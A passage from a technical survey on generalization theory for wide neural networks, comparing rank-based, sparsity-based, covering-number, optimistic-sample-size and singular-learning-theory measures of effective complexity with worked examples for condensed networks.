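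The condensed network with 1,000 neurons, 20 inputs and four groups has 21,000 weights. Using only the fact that its hidden matrix has rank four reduces the count to 5,080 (4,080 for the two factors and 1,000 output weights), while merging the neurons in each group reduces it to 84. With 10,000 examples, the square root of the ratio of parameters to examples is 1.45 for the full network, 0.71 using rank alone and 0.092 after merging.

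### Approximately low rank

Trained matrices rarely have an exactly low rank, but many of their singular values may be small. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* measures this with Schatten quasi-norms, which are based on the sum of the $p$-th powers of the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ for some $p$ between 0 and 2. Dividing by the largest singular value gives a soft version of the rank:

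$$r_p(W) = \sum_i \left(\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)^p .$$

At $p = 0$ this is the ordinary rank (counting only non-zero singular values), and at $p = 2$ it is the stable rank.

The theorem covers fully connected networks of depth $D$ with bounded inputs and a bounded loss. For a loss with slope at most 1, reference matrices of zero and the same $p$ in every layer, the gap is at most of order

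$$\sqrt{\frac{D^3}{n}} + D^{\frac{p}{p+2}}\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^D P^{\frac{2p}{p+2}}\; r_p(W_\ell)^{\frac{2}{p+2}}\;(m_\ell + m_{\ell-1})^{\frac{2p+2}{p+2}}}$$

up to logarithms and the confidence term. Here $m_\ell$ is the width of layer $\ell$, and $P$ is the largest input length times the product of the spectral norms.

The proof splits each matrix in two at a threshold on its singular values. Only a few singular values can exceed the threshold, so they form a low-rank matrix with few parameters to count. The rest form a matrix with a small Frobenius norm, for which a norm-based argument works well. The best threshold balances the two parts, and $p$ determines how much each contributes.

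Consider a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs whose singular values are $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$ The table shows this layer's term in the sum, which acts as a parameter count.

| $p$ | Soft rank | Term when $P = 1$ | Term when $P = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 248,000 | 1,560,000 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 96,000 | 2,080,000 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 115,000 | 11,500,000 |

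A moderate $p$ reduces the count by a factor of about 20 when the norms are small, but most of this benefit disappears when they are larger. The theorem holds for all values of $p$ at once and allows a different value in each layer, so one can choose the best values after training.

At $p = 0$, a layer of rank $r$ contributes $r(m_\ell + m_{\ell-1})$. If two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons each condense into four groups, the matrix between them contributes at most 8,000. That matrix has a million entries, and merging the neurons in each group would reduce it to 16. As in the two-layer case, low rank removes one factor of the width but not the other.

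In the paper's experiments, the bound grew more slowly with width than earlier bounds did. The MNIST networks had three non-linear hidden layers with 300 to 700 neurons. Extra linear layers and weight decay encouraged low rank. The CIFAR-10 networks had three convolutional and five fully connected layers, with spectral norms limited to 1. With a moderate fixed $p$, the CIFAR-10 bounds grew in proportion to width between 100 and 300 neurons, stayed roughly constant up to about 700, and grew again from 800 to 1,000. The bound based on counting all parameters kept growing linearly.

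These comparisons leave out constants and logarithms. In the explicit version of the theorem, for losses between 0 and 1, a factor of $960\log n/\sqrt n$ multiplies the complexity. With 60,000 examples, this factor alone is 43. According to the paper, its bounds are vacuous for large networks unless one optimises them aggressively.

### Ranks that do not multiply across layers

In a bound that multiplies the layers' Frobenius norms, $D$ layers of rank $r$ can contribute a factor of $r^{D/2}$, because a matrix of rank $r$ has a Frobenius norm of up to $\sqrt r$ times its spectral norm. Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, avoid this factor by bounding the Gaussian complexity, which uses normally distributed random numbers in place of random signs. Rademacher complexity is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25$ times the Gaussian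 complexity.

Their theorem assumes a piecewise linear activation function with slope at most 1, such as ReLU, and sets limits in advance on the rank and spectral norm of every layer. If all ranks are at most $r$ and all widths at most $m$, the Gaussian complexity is at most of order

$$C_1^D\,P\,D\,r\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} ,$$

where $P$ is the largest input length times the product of the spectral norm limits, and $C_1$ is an unspecified constant.

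The proof adds one layer at a time using a chain rule by Andreas Maurer. The term that each new layer adds to the bound depends on the diameter of the set of outputs the earlier layers can produce. On any single input, a ReLU network acts as a product of its weight matrices with some rows set to zero. The rank of a product is at most the smallest rank among its factors, so the diameter depends on the smallest rank so far rather than on the product of the ranks.

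The next table compares bounds for ten square weight matrices of width 1,000 and rank 4, with $P = 1$ and 10,000 examples. It omits constants and logarithms. The last row applies if the low rank comes from condensation into four groups in every layer.

| Bound | Complexity term |
|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms, with the factor $\sqrt D$ | 32 |
| Spectral margin bound | 20 |
| Gaussian complexity, if $C_1$ were 1 | 13 |
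| Soft-rank bound at $p = 0$ | 9 |
| Parameter count after merging | 0.4 |

The Gaussian bound is better than the older ones only if $C_1$ is close to 1. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* estimates that $C_1$ is at least 11, which would multiply the third row by more than $10^{10}$. Pinto and colleagues conjecture that the exponential factor comes from the proof and is not necessary. The factor of $2^D$ in the first peeling bounds also came from the proof and turned out to be avoidable.

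They also discuss neural collapse, in which a classifier's last layers map all examples of a class to nearly the same point. For a network with two classes, these layers have rank one. The layers after a rank-one layer then add little complexity if their combined slope is limited, as in the size-independent bound of Golowich and colleagues. The same applies to the two-layer network with one direction and $m$ different kinks, where counting parameters gives a bound that grows with $m$, but a limit on the slope gives one that does not.

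### Few active neurons per input

A ReLU network may activate only a small part of its hidden layer on any one input. Suppose at most $s$ of the $m$ hidden neurons are active on each input that can occur. Different inputs may activate different neurons, so the network may still use all $m$ of them across inputs.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, determine the Rademacher complexity of this class up to logarithms. Let $A$ be a limit on every neuron's amplitude $|a_j|\,\|w_j\|$, and $B$ a limit on its output weight times its bias, in absolute value. For inputs of length at most $R$,

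$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S \le C A R\,\min\Big\{ s,\ \sqrt{\frac{ms}{n}}\,\log^{3/2}(2n) \Big\} + \frac{sB}{\sqrt n}$$

for some constant $C$.

The term $\sqrt{ms/n}$ comes from a limit on total activity. Let $t_j$ be the number of training inputs on which neuron $j$ is active. Each input activates at most $s$ neurons, so the $t_j$ sum to at most $sn$. A neuron that is active on $t_j$ inputs can align with the random signs to about $AR\sqrt{t_j}$, because the other inputs contribute nothing. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

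$$\sum_j \sqrt{t_j} \le \sqrt{m \sum_j t_j} \le \sqrt{msn} ,$$

and dividing by $n$ gives the result. The logarithms arise because the neurons may choose their active sets after seeing the signs.

Without the sparsity condition, the path norm could be as large as $mA$, which gives a bound of order $mAR/\sqrt n$. Sparsity improves the rate by a factor of $\sqrt{m/s}$. It also removes a factor of $\sqrt d$ from an earlier result by Awasthi and colleagues, who had conjectured that this factor could be removed without the logarithms. Li and colleagues leave that stronger conjecture open.

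The theorem gives rates but not useful numerical bounds. Its proof permits a constant of about 217 for networks without biases, and with 10,000 examples the logarithmic factor multiplies the bound by another 31. With these values, one of two elementary bounds, $sAR$ or $2mAR/\sqrt n$, is always smaller than the theorem's bound for samples of fewer than $10^{18}$ examples.

The lower bound comes from completely condensed networks with an effective width of about $m/s$. Li and colleagues choose about $m/s$ perpendicular inputs and assign $s$ parallel neurons to each. On each input, only its own group is active, and the group can have either output sign, so the groups can fit the random signs independently. This gives a complexity of order $AR\sqrt{ms/n}$, which makes the upper bound nearly tight. Merging the neurons in these networks wouldn't reduce the complexity of the predictions.

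### Where the activity must be sparse

The result also depends on which inputs the sparsity condition covers. Suppose that the neurons have no biases and that at most $s$ of them are active at each point of a ball around the origin. The ball contains two opposite points that don't lie on the boundary of any neuron with non-zero weights, and each of these neurons is active at exactly one of the two points. So at most $2s$ neurons have non-zero weights. This limits the effective width, and the complexity is at most $4sAR/\sqrt n$, whatever the nominal width.

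The argument fails with biases, because each group can have a threshold so high that it is active only in a small cap at the edge of the ball. Li and colleagues show that if $B$ is at least about $0.87\,AR$, the ball has room for enough separate caps to restore the dependence on width, and the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of caps.

For these networks, low complexity would be necessary for learning as well as for the bound. Li and colleagues divide the outputs by their largest possible value and use a particular bounded loss. In this setting, if $B$ is at most $AR$, the best possible learning method has an expected error on the hardest distribution that exceeds that of the best network in the class by order $\sqrt{m/(sn)}$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $m/s$ is again roughly the number of groups.

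The definition of the function class includes the set of inputs on which activity is sparse, so observing that few neurons are active on the training examples is not enough.

### Measuring sparsity after training

In *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, Muthukumar and Sulam (2023) derive a PAC-Bayes bound that uses the activity of the trained network. A PAC-Bayes bound compares a distribution of networks around the trained one with a prior distribution chosen in advance. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which measures how much they differ. Adding more noise to the weights reduces the divergence, but too much noise changes the network's predictions.

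Inactive neurons allow more noise. If a neuron's weighted sum is well below zero, the neuron stays off when its weights change slightly, so noise in those weights has no effect on the output. For a network with $K$ hidden layers, the theorem states that

$$\text{error rate} \le \text{share with a small margin} + 2K \cdot \text{share with unstable activity} + \tilde O\Big(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{n}}\Big).$$

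Both shares are measured on the training examples. An example has unstable activity if, in some layer, too few neurons are safely inactive. One can choose the number of inactive neurons required in each layer from a list after training, but this requires a union bound, which loosens the generalisation bound.

The last term replaces the width of each layer with the number of neurons not required to be inactive, multiplied by a logarithm of the width. Muthukumar and Sulam call the resulting quantity an effective width, but it measures activity, not the number of distinct neurons. The input dimension still matters. In a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, of which at most 100 are active, the relevant quantity falls from about 6,070 to 2,960, which reduces the last term by a factor of 1.4 for fixed noise settings. Sparsity also lowers the margin that the first term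 requires.

Muthukumar and Sulam trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 to 1,000 neurons on MNIST, with a penalty that kept the weights close to the centre of the prior. When the prior was centred on a network trained on 5% of the data, the bound was non-vacuous at a width of 100. Most norm-based bounds are weaker than this, but sparsity is not the only reason for the result, because the prior already contains information about the task.

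Condensation doesn't guarantee sparse activity. In the example with four perpendicular groups of 250 neurons, a typical input activates about half the network. All the neurons in a group switch on together, so each active group adds 250 active neurons.

### Shared weights and degrees of freedom

Convolutional networks share weights. A layer with 32 filters of nine weights each has 288 weights, but written as a full matrix acting on a $28 \times 28$ image, it has about 17 million entries, most of them zero. The convolutional version of the theorem in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* counts each filter's weights once. At $p = 0$, a layer contributes its rank times the sum of the number of filters and the number of inputs to each filter.

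In general, if $q$ free numbers determine all the weights, a covering argument gives a bound of order $\sqrt{q/n}$ up to logarithmic factors, however many times the network reuses them. *Learning Compact Neural Networks with Regularization* (Oymak, 2018) uses a covering dimension of this kind for constraints that include weight sharing, sparsity and low rank.

For a condensed two-layer network without biases, the calculation is short. We can write the merged network as

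$$f(x) = \sum_{g=1}^k \pm\,[v_g \cdot x]_+ , \qquad \sum_g \|v_g\| \le \Lambda ,$$

because each output weight's absolute value can move inside its neuron. This leaves $kd$ free numbers and $k$ signs. Stacked into one vector, the $v_g$ have length at most $\Lambda$. If this vector moves by $\eta$, the output changes by at most $\sqrt k\,R\,\eta$. To approximate every output to within $\epsilon$, it is therefore enough to cover a ball of radius $\Lambda$ in $kd$ dimensions with balls of radius $\epsilon/(\sqrt k\,R)$, which takes at most

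$$N = 2^k\left(1 + \frac{2\Lambda R\sqrt k}{\epsilon}\right)^{kd}$$

networks. The argument for finite classes then applies. For a loss between 0 and 1 with slope at most 1, the gap is at most

$$2\epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The covering bound is 0.20 with 95% confidence for four groups, 20 inputs, $\Lambda = 10$, $R = 1$, 10,000 examples and $\epsilon = 0.01$. For the same network, the path-norm bound is 0.44 with a margin of 1, and the bound based on 32-bit weights is 0.31. For 1,000 separate neurons with the same path norm, the covering bound is about 3.3.

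The covering bound also depends little on the margin, because the margin appears only inside the logarithm. At a margin of 0.1, the covering bound rises from 0.20 to 0.23, while the path-norm bound rises to about 4. These figures assume that we limit the number of groups to four and the path norm to 10 in advance, but a union bound over both limits adds only about 0.01.

The architecture of a convolutional network determines which weights are equal, whereas in a condensed network this is known only after training. There are $k^m$ ways to assign $m$ neurons to $k$ groups, and a union bound over all assignments would raise the bound from 0.20 to 0.34 in this example, and by more in a wider network. Merging makes the union bound unnecessary, since every assignment leads to the same class of networks with $k$ neurons.

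## Does effective size predict how many samples a network needs?

Worst-case bounds are very loose for wide networks, so Xu and colleagues and others who study condensation have asked how few samples could be enough for such a network to recover a target function. A network recovers the target if, after training, it computes the target everywhere, not just on the sample. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Estimate Uncovers the Potential of Nonlinear Models*, call their answer the optimistic sample size. They assume that the network can represent the target exactly and that the labels contain no noise.

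### Counting independent derivatives

Let $\theta$ stand for all $p$ parameters of a model, and suppose that the setting $\theta'$ represents the target $f^*$. Close to $\theta'$, the model is almost linear in its parameters:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f^*(x) + \sum_{i=1}^p (\theta_i - \theta'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_i}(x;\theta').$$

Finding the target from a nearby starting point is then a linear regression, with the derivatives as its features. Such a regression needs as many samples as there are linearly independent features. Zhang and colleagues call this number the model rank,

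$$\mathrm{rank}(\theta') = \dim\,\mathrm{span}\Big\{\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_1}(\cdot\,;\theta'),\dots,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_p}(\cdot\,;\theta')\Big\}.$$

Several settings may represent the same target, and their ranks can differ. The optimistic sample size is the smallest rank among them.

A model with four parameters shows how this works:

$$f(x) = \theta_0 + \theta_1x_1 + \theta_2\theta_3x_2 .$$

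The derivatives of $\theta_0+\theta_1x_1+\theta_2\theta_3x_2$ with respect to its parameters are $1$, $x_1$, $\theta_3x_2$ and $\theta_2x_2$. The last two are multiples of the same function, so the rank is 3, unless $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ are both zero, when it is 2. The model can represent the target $1+x_1$ only if $\theta_2\theta_3=0$. Setting $\theta_2=0$ and $\theta_3=5$ gives rank 3, but setting both to zero gives rank 2, so the optimistic sample size for this target is 2. For any target that involves $x_2$, it is 3. The linear model $\theta_0+\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ can represent exactly the same functions, but its rank is 3 everywhere.

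Zhang and colleagues trained both models by gradient descent from initial weights with a standard deviation of $10^{-4}$. The nonlinear model recovered the targets $1$, $x_1$ and $1+x_1$ from two samples, while the linear model needed three. The gradient for $\theta_2$ is proportional to $\theta_3$, and vice versa, so when both start near zero, they hardly change while $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ fit the data. With larger initial weights, the nonlinear model loses this advantage.

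### Why the width drops out

Now take a two-layer tanh network without biases, $f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^m a_j\tanh(w_j\cdot x)$. Neuron $j$ contributes $d+1$ derivatives:

$$\tanh(w_j\cdot x) \quad\text{and}\quad a_j\tanh'(w_j\cdot x)\,x_i \quad\text{for } i = 1,\dots,d.$$

Two neurons with the same input weights contribute the same functions up to constant factors, so the second does not increase the rank. Neurons with different non-zero input weights contribute linearly independent functions, unless one weight vector is the negative of the other.

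Suppose the target is a sum of $k$ tanh neurons and no narrower network can represent it. A network of width $m$ can represent it in several ways:

- If its neurons condense into $k$ groups, the rank is $k(d+1)$.
- If $k$ neurons do all the work and all weights of the others are zero, the rank is again $k(d+1)$.
- If the surplus neurons have zero output weights but scattered input weights, each adds one derivative, and the rank is $k(d+1) + (m-k)$.

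Every representation of the target has a rank of at least $k(d+1)$, because it must include all $k$ of the target's neurons. The optimistic sample size is therefore $k(d+1)$ for any network of width $k$ or more. For a target with four neurons and 20 inputs, it is 84, even if the network has 1,000 neurons and 21,000 parameters.

For ReLU neurons, the derivative with respect to the output weight is a linear combination of the other $d$ derivatives, so each group contributes $d$ instead of $d+1$. The condensed ReLU network with four groups, used earlier as the example for the bounds, therefore has a model rank of 80. The counting bound for its merged version requires about 344,000 examples to bring the complexity term down to 0.1. However, that bound holds for any distribution, for noisy labels and for whichever four-neuron network training returns, while the figure of 80 assumes noise-free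 labels and training that starts near the solution.

Unlike extra neurons, extra connections raise the optimistic sample size. For $28\times28$ images and a target built from $k$ convolutional filters of size $3\times3$, it is $685k$ for a convolutional network. It rises to $6{,}760k$ if the filters no longer share weights across positions, and to $530{,}660k$ for a fully connected network.

### Predicted and observed sample sizes

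The main experiment uses a target with five inputs and three neurons,

$$f^*(x) = \sum_{s=1}^3 \tanh(0.6\,x_s + 0.8\,x_{s+1} + x_{s+2}),$$

which a convolutional network with a single filter can also represent. Zhang and colleagues fitted it with two-layer tanh networks, with biases, at 1, 3, 10, 34 and 100 times the smallest sufficient width. The inputs were standard normal, the training sets had between 1 and 63 samples, and the test set had 1,000. Training used full-batch gradient descent from initial weights with a standard deviation of $10^{-10}$, and the learning rate was tuned between 0.05 and 0.5 for good generalisation. A follow-up paper, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Local Linear Recovery Guarantee of Deep Neural Networks at Overparameterization*, adds a convolutional network without weight sharing.

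| Architecture | Parameters at 100 times the smallest width | Predicted samples at any width |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 700 | 7 |
| Convolutional, no weight sharing | 1,500 | 15 |
| Fully connected | 2,100 | 21 |

The 2023 paper describes the observed sample sizes as close to the predictions. The 2024 paper reports that, at every width above the smallest, the network needed more samples than predicted to bring the test error close to zero, but the number was much closer to the prediction than to the parameter count. The largest training set had 63 samples, which is three times the prediction for the fully connected network and nine times the prediction for the convolutional one. So the model rank predicts the rough scale of the required sample size much better than the parameter count does, at least for this target, with tiny initial weights and a tuned learning rate.

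Matrix completion gave a closer match. The model is a product of two $4\times4$ matrices, and the task is to recover a target matrix from some of its entries. For target ranks 1 to 4, the optimistic sample sizes are 7, 12, 15 and 16, and the model needed the same numbers of entries when trained from small initial weights. Larger initial weights increased the number needed.

There is no comparable formula for Transformers. Yaoyu Zhang's lectures *From condensation to generalization theory* (Zhang, 2025) instead estimate the optimistic sample size by experiment, as the smallest training set that gives almost perfect test accuracy under the best tuning. The tasks involved pairs of simple operations, such as additions. The estimate was about 1,800 samples in one case, and across tasks it followed the number of rules the model had to infer rather than the number of pairs it would have to memorise.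 This suggests that the complexity of the target matters, but the experiments don't test a prediction made from the model rank.

### What the best case assumes

The 2024 paper states the estimate as a theorem, assuming a differentiable model with one output, a target that the model can represent, noise-free labels, and a loss that is zero only for correct predictions. A target has a local linear recovery guarantee if, at some parameter setting that represents it, the target is the only function in the model's linear approximation that fits the sample. A sample of $n$ inputs that gives this guarantee exists if and only if $n$ is at least the optimistic sample size. For activation functions such as tanh, almost every sample of $n$ inputs then gives the guarantee.

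For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues prove that the optimistic sample size is at most the number of parameters in any narrower network of the same depth that can represent the target. The proof uses the embedding principle, which maps a parameter setting of the narrow network to one of the wide network without raising its rank.

Both papers state that these results do not guarantee that training from random weights will find the target. The claim that any stronger form of recovery requires local linear recovery is also only a conjecture.

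The model $\sum_j (a_j^2-b_j^2)\,x_j$ has an optimistic sample size of 1 for a target that depends on a single input, but this assumes that training starts near the target. A single sample with 100 non-zero inputs is consistent with 100 such targets, one for each input, so no training method could identify the right one from the sample alone. Starting near the target supplies the missing information. For $k$ relevant inputs out of $d$, the known guarantee for training from small weights needs on the order of $k\log d$ samples instead of $k$.

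Even training that starts next to the target may recover it only approximately, because a neural network isn't exactly linear in its parameters. Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, consider a network of two neurons with exponential activation and two inputs, fitted to a target made of one such neuron. The network has six parameters and its optimistic sample size is 3. With three samples, the parameter settings that give zero loss form a three-dimensional set around every setting that represents the target. The settings that represent the target form sets of only one or two dimensions, so arbitrarily close to each of them are networks that fit the data but compute a different function.

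Luo and colleagues prove that these imperfect solutions separate from the perfect ones as the sample grows. Each family of perfect solutions has its own threshold sample size, which is below the parameter count whenever the network is wider than the target requires. The theorem covers a broad class of smooth activation functions, including almost every horizontal shift of tanh.

Condensation can make such a threshold independent of the width. Suppose a tanh network has condensed into $k$ groups, with output weights $a_j$ of the same sign within each group, and each neuron's input vector is then moved away from the shared one by a small $\delta_j$. To second order, a group's output depends on the change in $\sum_j a_j$, the vector $\sum_j a_j\delta_j$ and the matrix $\sum_j a_j\delta_j\delta_j^\top$. With enough samples, fitting the data forces all three to be zero up to third-order terms.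 The terms of the matrix can't cancel because the $a_j$ have the same sign, so every $\delta_j$ must be zero if the deviations are small enough.

With five inputs and a bias, a group has $1 + 6 + 21 = 28$ such quantities, so 84 samples are enough for the three-neuron target at any width. If a network of width 300 instead has 297 surplus neurons with zero output weights and scattered input weights, separation takes 318 samples. Both sample counts are well above the optimistic figure of 21 and well below the network's 2,100 parameters.

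A small change in the target can also change the estimate abruptly. Adding a fourth neuron with a tiny output weight raises the optimistic sample size from 21 to 28, although the function hardly changes. A target that no narrower network represents exactly gets no reduction, even if a narrower network comes very close. Real data would require a version of the estimate that allows for noise and approximation error.

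### Functional dimension

Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues developed a closely related measure in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022). On a given set of inputs, the batch functional dimension is the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The full functional dimension is the largest such rank over all finite sets of inputs. Where the derivatives exist, this equals the model rank.

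One of their examples is a network with one input, two hidden neurons and seven parameters:

$$f(x) = \big[\,[2x-5]_+ + [-x+4]_+ + 1\,\big]_+ .$$

The network's functional dimension is 5, the largest possible for this architecture. Two parameters are redundant because rescaling a hidden neuron doesn't change the function. The remaining five are the positions of the two kinks, the slopes of the two outer pieces and the vertical offset.

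For an exactly condensed network, the full functional dimension falls to about the number of parameters of the merged network. In *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) found that the batch functional dimension decreased during training on MNIST, but the full functional dimension stayed close to the networks' number of parameters. So these networks had not condensed exactly into a few groups.

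They might still have condensed approximately, because an exact rank does not detect near-alignment. If 250 parallel neurons each turn by a different tiny angle, all their derivatives generally become independent and the rank rises again. A useful count must ignore very small singular values, so it depends on a tolerance, as a count of groups by cosine similarity does.

The batch functional dimension has a different limitation, which is that a low value on the training data may reflect simple inputs as well as a simple network. According to Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, the neurons' on–off patterns determine this dimension for almost all weights, and it can reach its maximum on corrupted or highly random inputs.

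### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures complexity by volume instead of rank. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of parameter settings near a minimum whose population risk is within $\epsilon$ of its value there. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\epsilon)\big)^{\mu-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\mu$ is a positive integer. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a measure of effective local complexity.

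If the loss rises quadratically in all $p$ directions, the parameter settings with loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form an ellipsoid with radii of order $\sqrt\epsilon$. Its volume is of order $\epsilon^{p/2}$, so $\lambda = p/2$. A flat direction adds nothing to $\lambda$, and a direction in which the loss rises like a fourth power adds 1/4 instead of 1/2. Directions can also interact, as when a surplus tanh neuron has output weight $a$ and input weight $b$, both near zero. The neuron adds about $abx$ to the output, so the loss rises like $a^2b^2$. The volume is then of order $\sqrt\epsilon\,\log(1/\epsilon)$, and the two parameters together add only 1/2 to $\lambda$.

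The coefficient has a direct link to prediction, but for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian predictor averages over all parameter settings, weighted by how well they explain the data and by a prior distribution. Its expected excess loss after $n$ examples, measured in log probability, is about

$$\frac{\lambda}{n} \qquad\text{instead of the classical}\qquad \frac{p}{2n},$$

where $\lambda$ is now the smallest local coefficient among the best parameter settings. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the cumulative form: the total excess loss over $n$ examples grows like $\lambda\log n$, minus a smaller term of order $\log\log n$ when $\mu$ is above 1. Unlike the bounds based on Rademacher complexity, this is an approximation for large $n$, and it doesn't apply to a single network trained by gradient descent.

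Surplus neurons raise the learning coefficient even though they leave the model rank unchanged. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives a formula for networks with one hidden layer that are wider than the target requires. Consider a target with one tanh neuron and one input, fitted by 100 such neurons without biases. Near zero, the 99 surplus neurons add

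$$\sum_j a_j\tanh(b_jx) = x\sum_j a_jb_j - \frac{x^3}{3}\sum_j a_jb_j^3 + \dots$$

Kurumadani explains the formula as dividing the surplus input weights, here 99, among powers of $x$, with each power using as many weights as its degree. The first nine odd powers use $1+3+\dots+17 = 81$ weights, and the remaining 18 cover 18/19 of the next, for a total of 9.95 powers. Half of this is 4.97, and the target neuron's two parameters add 1, so $\lambda \approx 5.97$. For tanh networks with one input, the formula agrees with an earlier exact result. With more inputs, it is in general only an upper bound.

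This value applies when all the surplus neurons are near zero. In a condensed network, all 100 neurons may contribute to the output. If their output weights have the same sign, the second-order expansion above shows that the loss rises quadratically in two directions, rises as a fourth power in 99, and is flat in another 99. The local coefficient is then $1 + 99/4 = 25.75$. The table doubles the learning coefficients to make them comparable to parameter counts.

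| Measure for the one-neuron target | Effective number of parameters |
|---|---|
| All parameters at width 100 | 200 |
| Twice $\lambda$, all neurons sharing the output | 51.5 |
| Twice $\lambda$, surplus neurons near zero | 11.9 |
| Model rank in either case | 2 |
| Parameters of the merged network | 2 |

With 10,000 examples, the Bayesian formula predicts an excess loss of about 0.0006 for the wide network and 0.0001 for a network with a single neuron. An estimate based on half the wide network's parameter count gives 0.01. The extra width therefore increases the predicted loss, but the increase grows slowly with width. At 10,000 neurons, $\lambda$ is about 51, roughly half the square root of the width. The optimistic estimate leaves out this increase because it assumes a start next to the target, while the Bayesian predictor also averages over settings in which the surplus neurons add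 small errors.

*Patterning* (2026) explains that the coefficient also affects which of several equally good solutions a Bayesian learner favours. The posterior weight near a solution scales roughly as $n^{-\lambda}$, so networks with surplus neurons near zero get much more weight than networks that share the output among all neurons. Gradient descent does not necessarily favour the same solutions. Dropout, for example, tends to spread the output equally across neurons.

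In practice, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient numerically, and Kurumadani cites three 2025 studies that do so. Lau and colleagues developed an estimator for large networks and found that it detects differences in complexity caused by common training techniques. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient during Transformer training and used its changes to identify stages, many of which coincided with changes in the model's internal structure and behaviour. Wang and colleagues used a refined version to study how attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that relate positions in the input, specialise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory to grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

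These studies use the coefficient to describe training, not to predict sample size. Kurumadani leaves open whether the theoretical upper bounds are useful for comparing real models. A direct test for condensation would be to estimate $\lambda$ before and after merging the neurons and compare both values with the number of samples needed to reach a given test error.

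## How far are computed bounds from measured test error?

Norm-based bounds for standard image classifiers exceed the measured test error by many orders of magnitude. Most bounds below the trivial level of 100% error are based on how far training moved the weights or how few bits can describe the trained network.

### Measuring from the initial weights

The path norm $\sum_j |a_j|\,\|w_j\|$ treats a network's random initial weights as complexity, although they carry no information about the data. Lei and Xie measure each neuron's distance from its initial weights $w_j^0$ instead:

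$$\kappa = \sum_{j=1}^m |a_j|\,\|w_j - w_j^0\| .$$

Their theorem covers two-layer networks with limits on the length of the output weight vector, $\|a\| \le A$, and on the total movement of the hidden weights. For ReLU networks with one output,

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_S \le \frac{A}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\,[w_j^0\cdot x_i]_+^2} \;+\; \kappa_{\max}\left(\frac{2+\sqrt5}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2} + \frac{c_m}{n}\,\Big\|\sum_i x_ix_i^\top\Big\|_\sigma^{1/2}\right),$$

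where $\kappa_{\max}$ is the largest $\kappa$ in the class and $c_m$ grows like $\sqrt{\log m}$.

The two terms come from writing each neuron's output as its initial output plus a change. With the hidden neurons frozen at their initial weights, the network is linear in its output weights, so the calculation for linear functions gives the first term.

The second term covers the changes. As with the ordinary path norm, Lei and Xie factor out $|a_j|\,\|w_j-w_j^0\|$ and bound the remaining ratio, which is the change in a neuron's output per unit of distance moved. Homogeneity no longer helps, because this ratio depends on the neuron's starting point and how far it moved. They therefore sort the distances into bands, each twice as wide as the last. Within a band the distance is known to within a factor of 2, so the contraction lemma applies. Taking the worst case over all bands and all $m$ starting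 points introduces the factor $c_m$.

They also prove a lower bound for ReLU networks. If the hidden weights may move a total distance of up to $r$, and the shortest initial weight vector has length $r_0 \le r$, the complexity is at least

$$\frac{A\,(r-r_0)}{4\sqrt2\,n}\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2} + \frac{A}{2\sqrt2\,n}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\,[w_j^0\cdot x_i]_+^2} .$$

When $r$ is well above $r_0$, this lower bound matches the upper bound up to a logarithm of the width. When the network moves less than the length of a single initial weight vector, only the second part remains, so the movement term in the upper bound has no matching lower bound in the case where the upper bound is most attractive.

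### Two-layer networks on pairs of image classes

Lei and Xie computed their bound, with all its constants, for two binary tasks, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart in 13,007 MNIST images and telling airplanes from automobiles in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks had between 64 and 262,144 hidden neurons on MNIST, and up to 131,072 on CIFAR-10. All weights started from Kaiming initialisation. Training stopped once the training error was below 0.1, or after 20 passes over the data for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10.

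For the margin loss with $\gamma = 1$, the bound stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks. None of the earlier bounds in the comparison did so in all settings. The widest MNIST network has about 268 million hidden weights, or more than 20,000 per training image.

A rough calculation reproduces the comparison with the ordinary path norm. In the usual form of Kaiming initialisation, the input weight vectors have length about $\sqrt2$ and the output weights have standard deviation $\sqrt{2/m}$, so the path norm starts at about $1.6\sqrt m$. With 13,007 images of unit length, the corresponding bound passes 1 at about 260 neurons and reaches 29 at the largest width. In the experiments, the distance $\kappa$ was much smaller than the path norm and hardly depended on the width.

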